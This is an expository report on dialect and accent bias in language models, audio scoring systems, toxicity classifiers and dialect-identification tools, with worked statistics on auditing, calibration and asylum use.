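Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters liked, didn't help with covert stereotypes either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without such feedback, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the favourability of the overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri compares the companies' approach to whack-a-mole, because they have improved only on the problems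 critics had already pointed out.

The paper's explanation is that the web contains a lot of mockery of AAE, including parodies, as well as openly racist text. Developers filtered out the open racism and trained against it, but had no equivalent measures for dialect prejudice. This is plausible, though the study did not test it by changing the training data.

Later work suggests that human feedback can add its own bias. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, which then scores answers in their place. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues gave reward models paired texts in African American and white mainstream English. The reward models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the African American texts, and frequently scored them lower than the white mainstream versions. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid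 the dialect. That fits the finding in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters systematically favored standard English when continuing African American English text.

### Newer models and side-by-side comparison

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test three newer models: Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, arranged as six opposites such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness. The models repeated the ratings five times, and the study used the most common one. The bias therefore appears in ratings a user would see, not only in hidden probabilities.

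To measure the size of the bias, the researchers used Cohen's d:

d = (average of standard rating − AAE rating) / (standard deviation of those differences)

If the standard versions scored an average of half a point higher for intelligence and the differences had a standard deviation of one point, d would be 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

When the models rated each tweet separately, AAE got worse ratings, as in the 2024 study. The gap grew when they saw both versions of a tweet together. The researchers argue that comparing texts side by side is closer to how companies would use a model, for example to rank job applicants. The gap did not grow consistently in other versions of LLaMA, so the increase may depend on the model.

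Comparing two tweets with the same meaning could also exaggerate the bias, because the model has little but dialect to distinguish them. Two real applicants also differ in experience, education and what they say. These differences could outweigh the effect of dialect, or that effect could remain unchanged and decide close cases. An experiment that varied dialect and qualifications together could settle this.

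Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. They present this as contrary to the 2024 result, in which models generated favorable descriptions of African Americans when asked about them explicitly. But the 2024 questions named a group of people rather than a dialect. Developers have trained their models not to insult Black people, and that training may not extend to the name of a dialect.

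Tests on German dialects gave a similar result. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui and colleagues paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German. The models associated dialect speakers with more negative traits, and naming the dialect increased the bias more than writing in it did. Bavarian speakers are not a racial minority in Germany, so racial prejudice can't fully explain dialect bias in language models.

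### Race or prestige

Most speakers of African American English (AAE) are Black, and the dialect has less prestige than standard American English. Comparing only these two varieties therefore can't show whether a model is responding to the speakers' race or to the dialect's low prestige.

Abdullah and his supervisor, Rita Orji, designed a study to separate the effects of race and prestige by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both are associated with Black speakers, but Nigerian Standard English is the language of education and government in Nigeria, while Pidgin has much less prestige. If the models responded only to race, both Nigerian varieties should do worse than standard American English. If they responded only to prestige, Pidgin and African American English should do worse, but Nigerian Standard English should not.

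The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties, and had ten open-weight models judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. The models produced over half a million scores for adjectives such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "corrupt". Dalhousie News reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Comparing the three roles can show whether a bias grows as the relationship becomes more personal, which matters because a landlord and someone looking for a roommate might use the same software.

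Hofmann and colleagues had already tested whether a prejudice against all dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the models' stereotypes about AAE, and concluded that neither could adequately do so. The German results don't contradict this, since a model could have learned both a general prejudice against low-prestige speech and a specific one against AAE.

### Training a model to ignore dialect

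One remedy is to train a model to give a text the same score whether it is written in standard English or African American English (AAE). Kondapally and colleagues did this with a method called counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. They used a model's own rating of the standard English version of a tweet as the correct answer for both versions, then trained it further until the ratings moved closer together. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this reduced the bias against AAE on five traits, including intelligence, politeness and articulation.

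The improvement was inconsistent when the model compared two tweets, and the bias remained strong when the prompt named the dialect. The model seems to have learned the right answer to one kind of question rather than a general rule that dialect is irrelevant. Prompting the models to avoid bias also helped in most cases, but the results varied between runs and with the prompt's wording.

Wu and colleagues tried activation steering, in which an operator adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal values while it runs to push its output in a certain direction. This takes less computation than retraining, and the operator can turn it off. But it only addresses whether a model continues AAE text in AAE, and a model could write the dialect fluently and still rate its speakers as less intelligent. The larger models that Hofmann and colleagues tested understood AAE better but showed stronger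 prejudice against its speakers.

### Accents in audio scoring

According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some employers use AI to transcribe interview answers and score candidates on clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools use it for oral reading tests.

An accent can lower such a score in two ways. In the older design, a speech recogniser turns the answer into text and another program scores the text. If the recogniser gets words wrong, the second program marks the candidate down for words they did not say. Axios notes that major recognisers make far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. In the newer design, a single audio model scores the recording. This design needs no transcript, but it lets the model respond to the voice itself, as Baugh's landlords did.

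A test of spoken English can reasonably deduct marks for pronunciation that listeners can't understand, but it has no good reason to deduct them for an Indian accent that listeners do understand. Similarly, a reading test should give a child credit for a word read correctly in AAE. An audit of a language test therefore has to separate intelligibility from accent, while an audit of interview scoring can treat any effect of accent as an error.

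Recent experiments on general audio models have mostly found small effects. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used cloned voices to give three models the same requests in six accents. The largest gap was in LFM2-Audio, whose answers to a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its answers to an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall, the gap was only 0.14 points. The models were equally polite across accents, with 88 percent of respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie.

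Even that result is uncertain. When another language model picked the best and worst answer in each of 238 groups, it chose the answer to the Eastern European accent as worst 52 times. With six accents, chance alone would give about 40. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

*VIBE* (2026) tested audio models on recordings of real people and measured how much the models' answers depended on accent. This measure averaged 8.25 for tasks where the model gives advice but only 1.97 for reviewing job candidates, the lowest of five tasks, which is mildly reassuring for interview scoring. The recordings came from only 24 speakers, but an earlier round with different recordings found the same pattern and ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.76). The choice of model therefore matters, and a company could compare several before buying one.

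The order of the answer options in a test can affect a model's accuracy more than the speaker's accent does. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) measured how well audio models answer spoken multiple-choice questions. The more accurate of two Voxtral models, made by the French company Mistral, got 80.5 percent right with an American woman's voice and 79.25 percent with an Indian one. With the options in reverse order, it got 75.75 percent right with the American voice and 78.25 percent with the Indian one. A test that used only one order would have found a small bias for or against the Indian voice, depending on the order.

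In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed the volume, content and emotional delivery of recordings and had six audio models judge their quality. The models consistently gave louder audio higher ratings and treated emotional delivery as a sign of quality. That could hurt candidates with cheap microphones, or those from places where people speak quietly in formal situations. Volume could also explain a difference in ratings between two groups of speakers, so accent tests need recordings of equal volume.

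Even a small bias can keep people from being hired when an employer uses a cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the top 10 percent of candidates get an interview. If the model lowers the scores of an equally qualified group by a tenth of a standard deviation, only 8.4 percent of that group will get an interview, so about one in six of those who should have got one will not.

### How AAE came to look toxic

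Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and these classifiers flag posts in AAE more often than they should. Researchers can trace this problem to particular labels, unlike the stereotypes in language models.

To build a toxicity classifier, developers pay people to read thousands of posts and mark the offensive ones. These annotators usually see only the text, not who wrote it, to whom, or in what tone, and many don't speak AAE. Some expressions that are harmless among AAE speakers look rude to outsiders. For example, "his ass" can simply mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity scorer from a Google sister company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent.

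A classifier learns its annotators' mistaken judgments along with their sound ones. Suppose that annotators mark 40 percent of tweets containing "finna" (about to) as offensive, compared with 10 percent of other tweets. A classifier will then match their labels better if it raises the offensiveness score of every tweet containing "finna", even if none of those tweets insults anyone. The usual accuracy test won't reveal the mistake, because its labels come from the same annotators and a classifier that repeats their errors will score higher.

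Sap and colleagues found that features of AAE correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used collections of tweets. When they trained classifiers on these collections and ran them on other tweets, the classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in AAE or if its author identified as African American. The second comparison doesn't depend on a dialect classifier to decide which tweets count as AAE.

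A higher rate of flags doesn't prove bias, since one set of tweets could contain more insults than another. The researchers therefore ran an experiment and found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in AAE. The tweets had not changed, so at least some of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

### Removing dialect or teaching it

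That experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to tell annotators what dialect each text is in. This is one of the better uses of a dialect classifier, but someone has to relabel the data.

Other researchers have tried to correct the classifier without changing the labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, from 2020, uses adversarial training to stop the toxicity classifier from relying on a post's dialect. The resulting classifier flagged substantially fewer harmless AAE posts, with little loss in overall performance. But if the training removes all information about dialect, the classifier can't learn that "his ass" means one thing in AAE and another in a standard English insult.

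Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth took the opposite approach in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024). They trained one model to do two jobs, detecting biased language and recognising AAE. In general, such training minimises a combined error:

total error = error on biased language + λ × error on dialect

The constant λ sets how much the second task counts. Both tasks share most of the network, so the model has to represent dialect accurately and may learn which features belong to the dialect and which to the abuse. The researchers tested the method on five aspects of biased language, including lewdness, and found that adding the dialect task made the results fairer and detection more reliable.

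Adversarial training is meant to keep a model from identifying AAE, whereas multitask training produces a model that can identify it. A platform that installs a multitask model to protect AAE speakers therefore also acquires a tool for finding them. After training, the developers can reduce this risk by deleting the part of the network that outputs the dialect, although someone with access to the rest could probably train a replacement.

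Neither method repairs the labels. If annotators wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that correctly labels it harmless will lose accuracy on a test that uses the annotators' labels. Developers who choose between models by accuracy alone would be inclined to reject the fairer one.

### Whether paired texts differ only in dialect

Smith's interview with Abdullah and Orji contains the central claim of every matched-guise test, that any difference in the judgments must come from the dialect because the versions of a text have the same meaning. This is true only if the versions differ in nothing but dialect, and versions of tweets often differ in other ways.

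In the pair about bad dreams, "cus" becomes "because" and "feelin" becomes "feel". These changes make the text more formal as well as less like AAE, and many white teenagers also write "cus". Online workers wrote the translations and may have toned down some of the tweets. Every pair also matches an original AAE tweet with a standard English translation, so a model that rated translations higher than spontaneous writing would appear prejudiced against AAE.

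Two of Hofmann and colleagues' results answer much of this. In the unmatched version of the test, both sets of tweets were originals, and the results were similar. The two groups may write about different topics in that version, but topic can't explain the results for the matched pairs. The researchers also tested eight features of AAE one at a time, such as the habitual "be" and leaving out "is" or "are". Each triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more features triggered them more strongly. Informal spelling may account for part of the effect, since one of the eight features was writing "-in" for "-ing", but it can't account for the effect of "finna" or a missing verb.

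### What tweets represent

The 2,019 tweets are not a typical sample of AAE. Kondapally and colleagues explain that the collection's compilers kept only tweets that the Blodgett model assigned to AAE with 99.9 percent confidence. Such tweets are likely to be full of the dialect's most distinctive features. Since more features produce stronger stereotypes, the tests probably overstate the penalty for someone who uses a few AAE features in otherwise standard text.

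Most people write differently to an employer than to their friends. A Black applicant's cover letter may contain no African American English, in which case the dialect can't affect the model's output. The risk is greater where people can't easily switch or don't know that anyone is judging them, such as in a chat with a rental company's software, a recorded interview or old social media posts. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some employers already analyse applicants' posts automatically.

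Spoken AAE might produce larger or smaller effects than tweets. Writing omits most of the pronunciation that Baugh's landlords heard, but spelling on social media reflects some of it. The experiments on audio models don't resolve this because their reported results are mostly for regional and foreign accents.

### From test prompts to real decisions

In one task, a language model decides a murder case from a single tweet, which no court does. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the details of their tasks are artificial, but argue that the results are still a warning because companies are building such models into hiring and legal software. The experiments show that the models have a prejudice that could affect a decision, but not how much it would matter next to a criminal record, a credit history or ten years of relevant experience.

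The landlord experiment had an advantage here because the landlords believed the calls were real, and an appointment is part of renting an apartment. An equivalent test of software would send matched applications or recordings through a screening product that companies use and count who gets through. The published studies have instead tested general-purpose models with prompts written by researchers, and the models that Kondapally and colleagues tested were already well behind the best ones available.

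An experiment on human employers suggests how to make such a test more informative. *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (2025) randomly assigned participants acting as employers to hear a worker's accent or not, then rewarded them for honest estimates of the worker's performance in mathematics and verbal reasoning. The researchers could compare these estimates with the workers' measured performance. Most tests of language models don't allow this comparison, because they ask for judgments that testers can't check, such as whether the person who wrote a tweet is lazy. An audit that used recordings of people whose work had already been assessed could measure how much a model underestimates speakers of a dialect, as well as whether it treats them differently.

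## Tests that show which groups bear the errors

An average accuracy figure hides most of the failures described so far. A classifier can score 85 percent by recognising microphones, or by labelling nearly all city speakers correctly and only half of the villagers. Finding such faults takes several tests, because each test misses some. Researchers have tried most of these tests on at least one language or accent classifier. The authorities have published only average figures for the asylum and police tools.

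### Keeping speakers, sources and topics apart

Developers usually train a classifier on one part of a collection of recordings and test it on the rest. If they divide the collection by clip, the same people speak in both parts. In *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, He and Beigi (2026) measured how much this inflates the score. They used recordings of 24 people speaking English, four for each of six first languages. For the stricter test, they trained on three speakers per language, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on every speaker once.

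| Test recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New clips of the speakers used in training | 100% |
| New speakers from the same collection | 81.4% |
| Other collections | 44.5% |

The 44.5 percent figure comes from a model that scored 99.8 percent on new clips of familiar speakers. The 81.4 percent figure is also uncertain because there were so few speakers, and it varied from 79 to 87 percent depending on which speakers were tested.

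Some speech tasks lose much less when test speakers are kept out of the training data. *WAXAL* (2026), which describes a collection for recognising speech in African languages, reports that more than 94 percent of the improvement from training remained when speakers were separated this way in 13 languages. The difference makes sense because a familiar voice can be enough for a classifier to label the speaker's accent, but it doesn't help a recogniser predict the next words.

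Testing on new speakers is not enough if they come from the same source as the training data. He and Beigi also trained a six-accent model only on outside collections. It labelled every comparable test clip from outside sources correctly but only 16 percent of clips from the 24 speakers, about the same as guessing. It had probably learned to recognise the collections rather than the accents.

An easy check is to run the classifier on silence, where any score above chance must come from the recordings rather than the speech. Van Leeuwen and Orr describe an experiment by Bock and Shamir with VoxForge, a collection of recordings sent in by volunteers with eight regional accents. One second of silence from each recording was enough to identify the accent perfectly.

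Training and test data also need to cover different topics, as they did in Găman and colleagues' work on French news. But no way of splitting the data can expose a cue that all the sources share. If every recording from a war zone is a phone call, a classifier that relies on the sound of phone lines will still pass tests with new speakers and new topics. A single low score on unfamiliar recordings doesn't show developers what went wrong, so it also helps to test several kinds of recording separately, as Sullivan and colleagues suggest for future rounds of the NADI contest.

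### Error rates by group

Suppose a classifier is tested on 900 majority speakers and 100 minority speakers, and it correctly labels 93 percent of the majority speakers and 60 percent of the minority speakers.

| Group | Speakers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 837 | 63 |
| Minority | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 897 | 103 |

The overall accuracy is 89.7 percent, but the minority makes up a tenth of the speakers and bears 39 percent of the errors. Averaging the two groups' accuracy rates gives a lower figure, 76.5 percent, though only the separate rates show which group bears the errors.

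A group's error rate is reliable only if enough of its members are tested. With 100 minority speakers, a measured rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with 20 it is about 21 points. Recording each of the 20 five times doesn't help much, because a tool that misclassifies one of a person's clips tends to misclassify the others too. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) follows good practice by giving a 95 percent confidence interval for each group when it compares speech recognisers' errors by gender, age, ethnicity and accent. Error rates are also needed for combinations of traits. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a review of such comparisons, mentions one in which recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects, a problem that separate figures for women and for dialect speakers could have understated.

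One of the most thorough breakdowns of classifier results covers languages rather than dialects. In *Anuvani-LID*, Fernandes and Choudhary (2026) tested a program that identifies India's 22 official languages and Indian English on 300 clips of each, from speakers who were not in its training data. The F1 score was above 0.97 for several languages but only 0.84 for Hindi.

Even a separate score for each label can hide errors that fall mostly on one group within that label. India's census counts 56 mother tongues as Hindi. On a separate collection of dialectal Hindi, the program labelled 19 percent of the clips as Urdu. Many Indians associate Urdu with Muslims, so an official who treated the label as a clue to religion would misjudge many of these speakers. Fernandes and Choudhary advise against using the output as a proxy for ethnicity, religion or nationality. They also acknowledge that they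 did not compare errors for men and women, although only about a third of the training speech with a recorded gender came from women.

No published study appears to report a dialect classifier's errors for people from border regions or with long migration histories. CELIA plans to establish when an automatic tool is reliable, which should require such figures. Testers would need to know where each speaker had lived, at what ages, and which languages the family spoke. They would also have to decide which answers count as correct, since "Syria" and "Iraq" are both partly right for the young man in Matras's case who left Syria at eight. An asylum office can avoid this difficulty by comparing how often the tool contradicts true accounts from each group.

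### Changing the name, topic or voice

A counterfactual test changes something that should not affect the label and checks whether the label changes. In 2025, Uluslu and colleagues changed names and stereotyped topics, though they were testing the classification of first languages rather than dialects. The voice conversion experiments of the same year changed the speaker's voice.

Testers should record which way the labels change as well as how many change. Suppose testers replace the Hindu names in 1,000 Bengali texts with Muslim ones, and 80 labels change. If 40 texts move from "Indian" to "Bangladeshi" and 40 move the other way, the classifier is unstable. If 75 of the 80 become "Bangladeshi", it is treating Muslim names as evidence of foreign nationality.

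Changing the voice must also leave the dialect unchanged, which is hard to guarantee with audio. *EZ-Ar-VC* reports listeners' ratings of converted Arabic speech for accentedness and for how different the new voice sounded from the old one. Without a check on accent, a changed label could be the result of the converter altering the accent. *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a quicker method, which measures the accent of artificial speech with an accent classifier. This is risky in a test of whether accent classifiers rely on voices, because the classifier used for measuring may rely on them too.

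A classifier that gives everyone the same label would pass all these tests. Testers therefore also need the opposite test, in which they change only the dialect and expect the score to change. They can use the minimal pairs written by Demszky and colleagues, such as "chair is black" and "the chair is black".

Researchers can also change the program's internal values instead of the recording. Fernandes and Choudhary found that a simple classifier could use their program's internal values to identify which collection a clip came from, with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for always guessing the largest collection. When they removed the part of the values that carried this information, the score for identifying languages changed by only 0.1 points, so the program hardly used it. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a dialect network retained information about the recording channel, but they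 did not test the effect of removing it.

All these methods are limited to the cues that testers think to change. A test that swapped names would have missed the remark about espresso that misled the models in Uluslu and colleagues' experiment.

### Speakers the labels don't cover

Officials will use the program on some people whose dialect it has no label for. Testers should include such speakers in their tests and allow the program to give no answer.

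Fernandes and Choudhary tested whether low confidence could identify clips outside their 23 languages. They measured how often a clip in a known language got a higher top share than an outside clip, where 50 percent is no better than chance and 100 percent is perfect. The result was 89 to 91 percent for music and non-Indian languages but 84 percent for Chhattisgarhi, a close relative of Hindi. Rejection worked worst for the close relative, and officials usually need to tell close relatives apart.

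A high confidence threshold doesn't stop a model from mislabeling accents it has no label for. The researchers He and Beigi ran their six-accent model on outside recordings that included British and Singaporean English, neither of which it had a label for. They kept only answers with at least 95 percent confidence, up to 500 per label, and still had 2,606 clips. A version with labels for those two accents produced only 1,037 such answers, mostly for the new labels, so many of the first model's confident answers were probably wrong. Retraining the first model on its confident answers lowered its accuracy on new speakers from 86 to 83 percent.

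The usual way of scoring tests discourages caution. In *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark for audio models in Southeast Asian languages, a vague, hedging or empty answer to a dialect question scores zero, the same as a wrong one. A model that is 20 percent sure therefore does better on average by guessing. To change this, testers can subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer and score no answer as zero. Answering then pays only if the probability p of being right satisfies

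p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3, the program should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

Letting a classifier decline to answer can also change the form of the harm without reducing it. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example declines to label 40 of the 900 majority speakers and 50 of the 100 minority speakers, and gets 870 of the remaining 910 right. Its accuracy rises from 89.7 to 95.6 percent, but half of the minority now gets no answer, compared with about 4 percent of the majority. If an official finds a missing answer suspicious, the minority is worse off than before.

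Testers can measure whether an inconclusive result justifies suspicion. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that inconclusive results have a likelihood ratio, as other results do. For an asylum tool, this ratio is the share of false claims that get an inconclusive result divided by the share of true claims that get one. If both shares are 10 percent, the ratio is 1 and the official should ignore the inconclusive result.

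### Calibration and the weight of evidence

A program that reports its confidence as a percentage should be right that percentage of the time. To test this, Fernandes and Choudhary sorted their program's answers into 15 bands by confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences. The average difference was 0.054, or about 5 percentage points. They then divided all the raw scores by 0.674, a number they had chosen using separate recordings, before applying softmax, and the average difference fell to 0.008. Dividing by a number below 1 raises the highest percentage, so the program's original confidence had been too low. In the earlier example with four Arabic labels, the same correction would raise Gulf's 85 percent to about 94 percent.

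A program that is well calibrated on average can still be badly calibrated for a minority. Suppose an asylum office has a tool with the accuracy in the 900-and-100 example, and the tool is equally accurate for true and false claims. Across everyone tested, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.897 / 0.103 = 8.7. The ratio is 13.3 for majority speakers but only 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for minority speakers. An official who relies on the average would give a flag against a minority speaker almost six times the weight it should have.

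Many forensic scientists already report evidence as likelihood ratios. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the supporters of this approach. To test a system that produces such ratios, researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or C_llr. If LR is the likelihood ratio for a false claim, as before, then

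C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over false claims + average of log₂(1 + LR) over true claims]

A perfect system scores 0. A system that always returns a ratio of 1 provides no information and scores 1. A system that returns extreme ratios favoring the wrong answer can score far above 1. The two tools below both correctly classify 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, but they report different ratios.

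| Tool | LR for a flag | LR for no flag | C_llr |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| B | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 |

Tool A gives a likelihood ratio of 9, which its accuracy justifies (0.9 / 0.1 = 9). Its penalty for each truthful person it flags is log₂(10), or about 3.3. Tool B exaggerates the ratio to 1,000, so its penalty for the same mistake is log₂(1,001), or about 10. By this measure, Tool B is no better than having no tool, although an accuracy test would rate the two tools as equal.

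*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) explains how to separate the part of a tool's cost that comes from exaggeration from the part that comes from inability to tell the cases apart. Testers recalibrate the results as well as possible and compute the cost again. Both tools would then score 0.47, so the other 0.53 of tool B's cost comes from exaggeration, which its developers could correct.

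There is no accepted pass mark. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found that the scores reported for speaker recognition ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98, partly because researchers used different recordings. An agency could still compare several tools on the same recordings and reject any that scored close to 1. The formula weighs both kinds of error equally, but an asylum office may consider it worse to disbelieve a truthful refugee than to miss a false claim.

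The test recordings have to resemble those in real cases. *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) reports such a test for speaker recognition under casework conditions. A similar test of DIAS would use short phone recordings of real applicants. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, point out that nobody has clearly defined how close the match must be, so opposing experts can dispute it. Brown (2017), in *Considering Accent Recognition Technology for Forensic Applications*, tested accent recognition with police work in mind. No C_llr appears to be public for any dialect tool that an asylum office uses.

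### A map instead of a country

A country label treats a mistake of ten kilometres across a border as an error and a mistake of 500 kilometres within the country as a success. Van Leeuwen and Orr proposed replacing the label with a map that shows how probable each place is:

P(place | speech) = P(speech | place) × P(place) / P(speech)

In their fuller version, the map covers every place where the person has lived and gives more weight to the ages when people pick up accents most easily. The map for the young man who moved from Syria to Iraq would have two peaks. For speech typical of Daraa, the map would cover both sides of the Jordanian border, and an official could see that the recording did not show which side the speaker came from.

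P(place) is the probability of each place before anyone hears the recording, and van Leeuwen and Orr suggest basing it on population. This can mislead. If someone's speech fits two towns equally well, and one has 900,000 people and the other 100,000, the map will show 90 percent for the larger town. They leave open whether to remove this effect. For an asylum interview it would be better to remove it, so that the map shows only what the speech adds to the other evidence.

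Testers can check such a map by having the program draw an area that should contain the speaker's home 90 percent of the time, then counting how often it does for each group. They should also report the size of the area, since one that covered the whole Middle East would pass easily. Van Leeuwen and Orr considered scoring maps by distance, but found that their formula would give even a perfect map an error if the speaker's origin was spread over several places. They proposed the task but did not build a program to do it, and there appears to be no published test of such a program on migrants.

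### Testing the official and the tool together

A good tool can still make decisions worse if officials trust it too much. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a dialect classifier and the officials who use it. The comparison Bocklet reported for DIAS measured the software and the human experts separately.

Such an experiment would use past cases in which the applicant's origin later became certain. Researchers would randomly assign officers to receive the file with no dialect report, with the real report, or with a deliberately false one. If officers without a report wrongly disbelieve 10 percent of truthful applicants, and officers with a false report disbelieve 40 percent, then the false report has misled officers in at least 30 percent of these cases. A correct report might help as much as a false one harms, so the researchers would also need to know how often the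 tool is wrong for each group.

The same design could test whether it matters when officers see the report. BAMF gives it to them before the interview, but they could instead write down their own view before seeing it. However, an experiment can't reproduce the pressure of a full caseload, and cases where the correct answer is known for certain may be easier than the rest.

### Auditing other systems with a dialect classifier

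The same kinds of errors matter when a dialect classifier is used to protect people. A company that doesn't know who its users are can use a classifier to label a sample of recordings by dialect, then compare its speech recogniser's errors for dialect speakers with those for everyone else.

Maronikolakis and colleagues audited three collections of tweets that annotators had marked as neutral, offensive or hateful. They used the Blodgett classifier to find tweets in African American English (AAE). In one collection, annotators had marked 52 percent of the standard English tweets as neutral but only 3 percent of the AAE tweets. In another, the figures were 81 and 13 percent. In the third, annotators had marked the AAE tweets as neutral more often, at 46 percent compared with 38 percent of the standard English tweets. The researchers could therefore identify which collections most needed checking,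 even though the tweets came without information about race.

Errors in the dialect classifier change the measured gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 30 percent of words wrong for dialect speakers and 15 percent for everyone else, a gap of 15 points. Of 1,000 users, 100 speak the dialect. The classifier correctly labels 80 of them but also labels 90 of the other 900 as dialect speakers.

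| Classifier's label | Dialect speakers | Others | Measured word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 80 | 90 | 22.1% |
| Not dialect | 20 | 810 | 15.4% |

The measured gap is only 6.7 points, less than half the true one, because most people in the "dialect" group don't speak the dialect. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (share of "dialect" labels that are right + share of "not dialect" labels that are right − 1)

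Here the bracketed term is 0.47 + 0.98 − 1, or about 0.45. If experts check a random sample of both labels, the company can estimate this term and divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap.

This correction works only if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the recogniser's. If noise on the line causes the classifier to label speech as dialect and the recogniser to fail, the audit will find a gap even where none exists. If the classifier detects only the people with the strongest dialect, the gap will look larger than it is for most speakers. The tweets have a similar problem. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that hate speech detectors reacted to a form of the n-word that is part of AAE. The same word probably helped the Blodgett classifier identify tweets as AAE, so the audit may have selected tweets that annotators were especially likely to call offensive.

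The sample that experts check must also be chosen without using the classifier. On the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, the Blodgett classifier labelled about 98 percent of the texts as expected. But the AAE tweets were in that collection only because the same classifier had picked them out, so this figure doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy.

### Asking people instead

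People can also report their own background, so testers don't have to guess it from their speech. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* uses ethnic categories that the speakers in one collection chose. A well-known comparison found that recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made more errors for Black speakers than for white ones, and it didn't depend on a dialect classifier because it grouped speakers by race.

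Ethnicity is an imperfect guide to dialect, though. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest. Black speakers said "-in" for "-ing" an average of 5.3 times each, and speakers in the other groups averaged 3 to 3.5 times. An audit by ethnicity alone would miss white speakers whose use of "-in" also causes recognition errors. It is better to also ask people where they grew up and what they speak at home.

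Data from volunteers also has gaps. In the Dutch project that van Leeuwen and Orr describe, only about half the participants said where they came from and 31 percent gave a birth year, partly because the app spread its questions over several sessions. Young adults were the largest group. Just 0.5 percent of participants admitted to answering untruthfully, and participants' places of origin were distributed much like the population. The project kept email addresses separate from the data researchers saw, and participants could ask to be removed from the database.

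Consent means less when the person asking for it has power over the person being asked. An asylum applicant may fear that refusing to take part in a test will count against them, so an asylum office should recruit people whose cases are closed, through an organisation that doesn't report to it. A company has an easier task because it can pay speakers of each dialect to use its service and measure the errors directly, without labelling any other customer. That should be its first choice wherever it can find such speakers. The company can use a classifier to check whether the paid speakers' problems also occur in ordinary traffic. This requires only the totals for each group, so the company can delete each person's label.

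## Refusals, release limits and law

A company can prevent misuse of its dialect labels by deleting them after an audit, but anyone with a recording can produce new ones, because some general audio assistants will name an accent on request and several research groups have published downloadable classifiers. Developers can train assistants to refuse, researchers can limit what they release, and lawmakers can restrict what users do with a label.

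### What an assistant should decline to guess

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, processes speech directly instead of working from a transcript, so it can respond to how people sound. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, defines "ungrounded inferences" as guesses about a speaker that audio alone cannot support, such as race, intelligence, religion or criminal history. It defines "sensitive trait attributions" as guesses that audio could plausibly support, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to make ungrounded inferences but to answer questions about sensitive traits cautiously, for instance by saying that a speaker sounds British based on the audio.

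This distinction works for intelligence and accent, but it puts nationality in the wrong group. A Palestinian who grew up in Damascus may sound Syrian, but nobody can determine their citizenship from their accent. OpenAI also names surveillance as a risk of attributing sensitive traits. Hedging the answer does little to reduce that risk, because an agency sorting thousands of calls can record "Syrian" and ignore the caveat.

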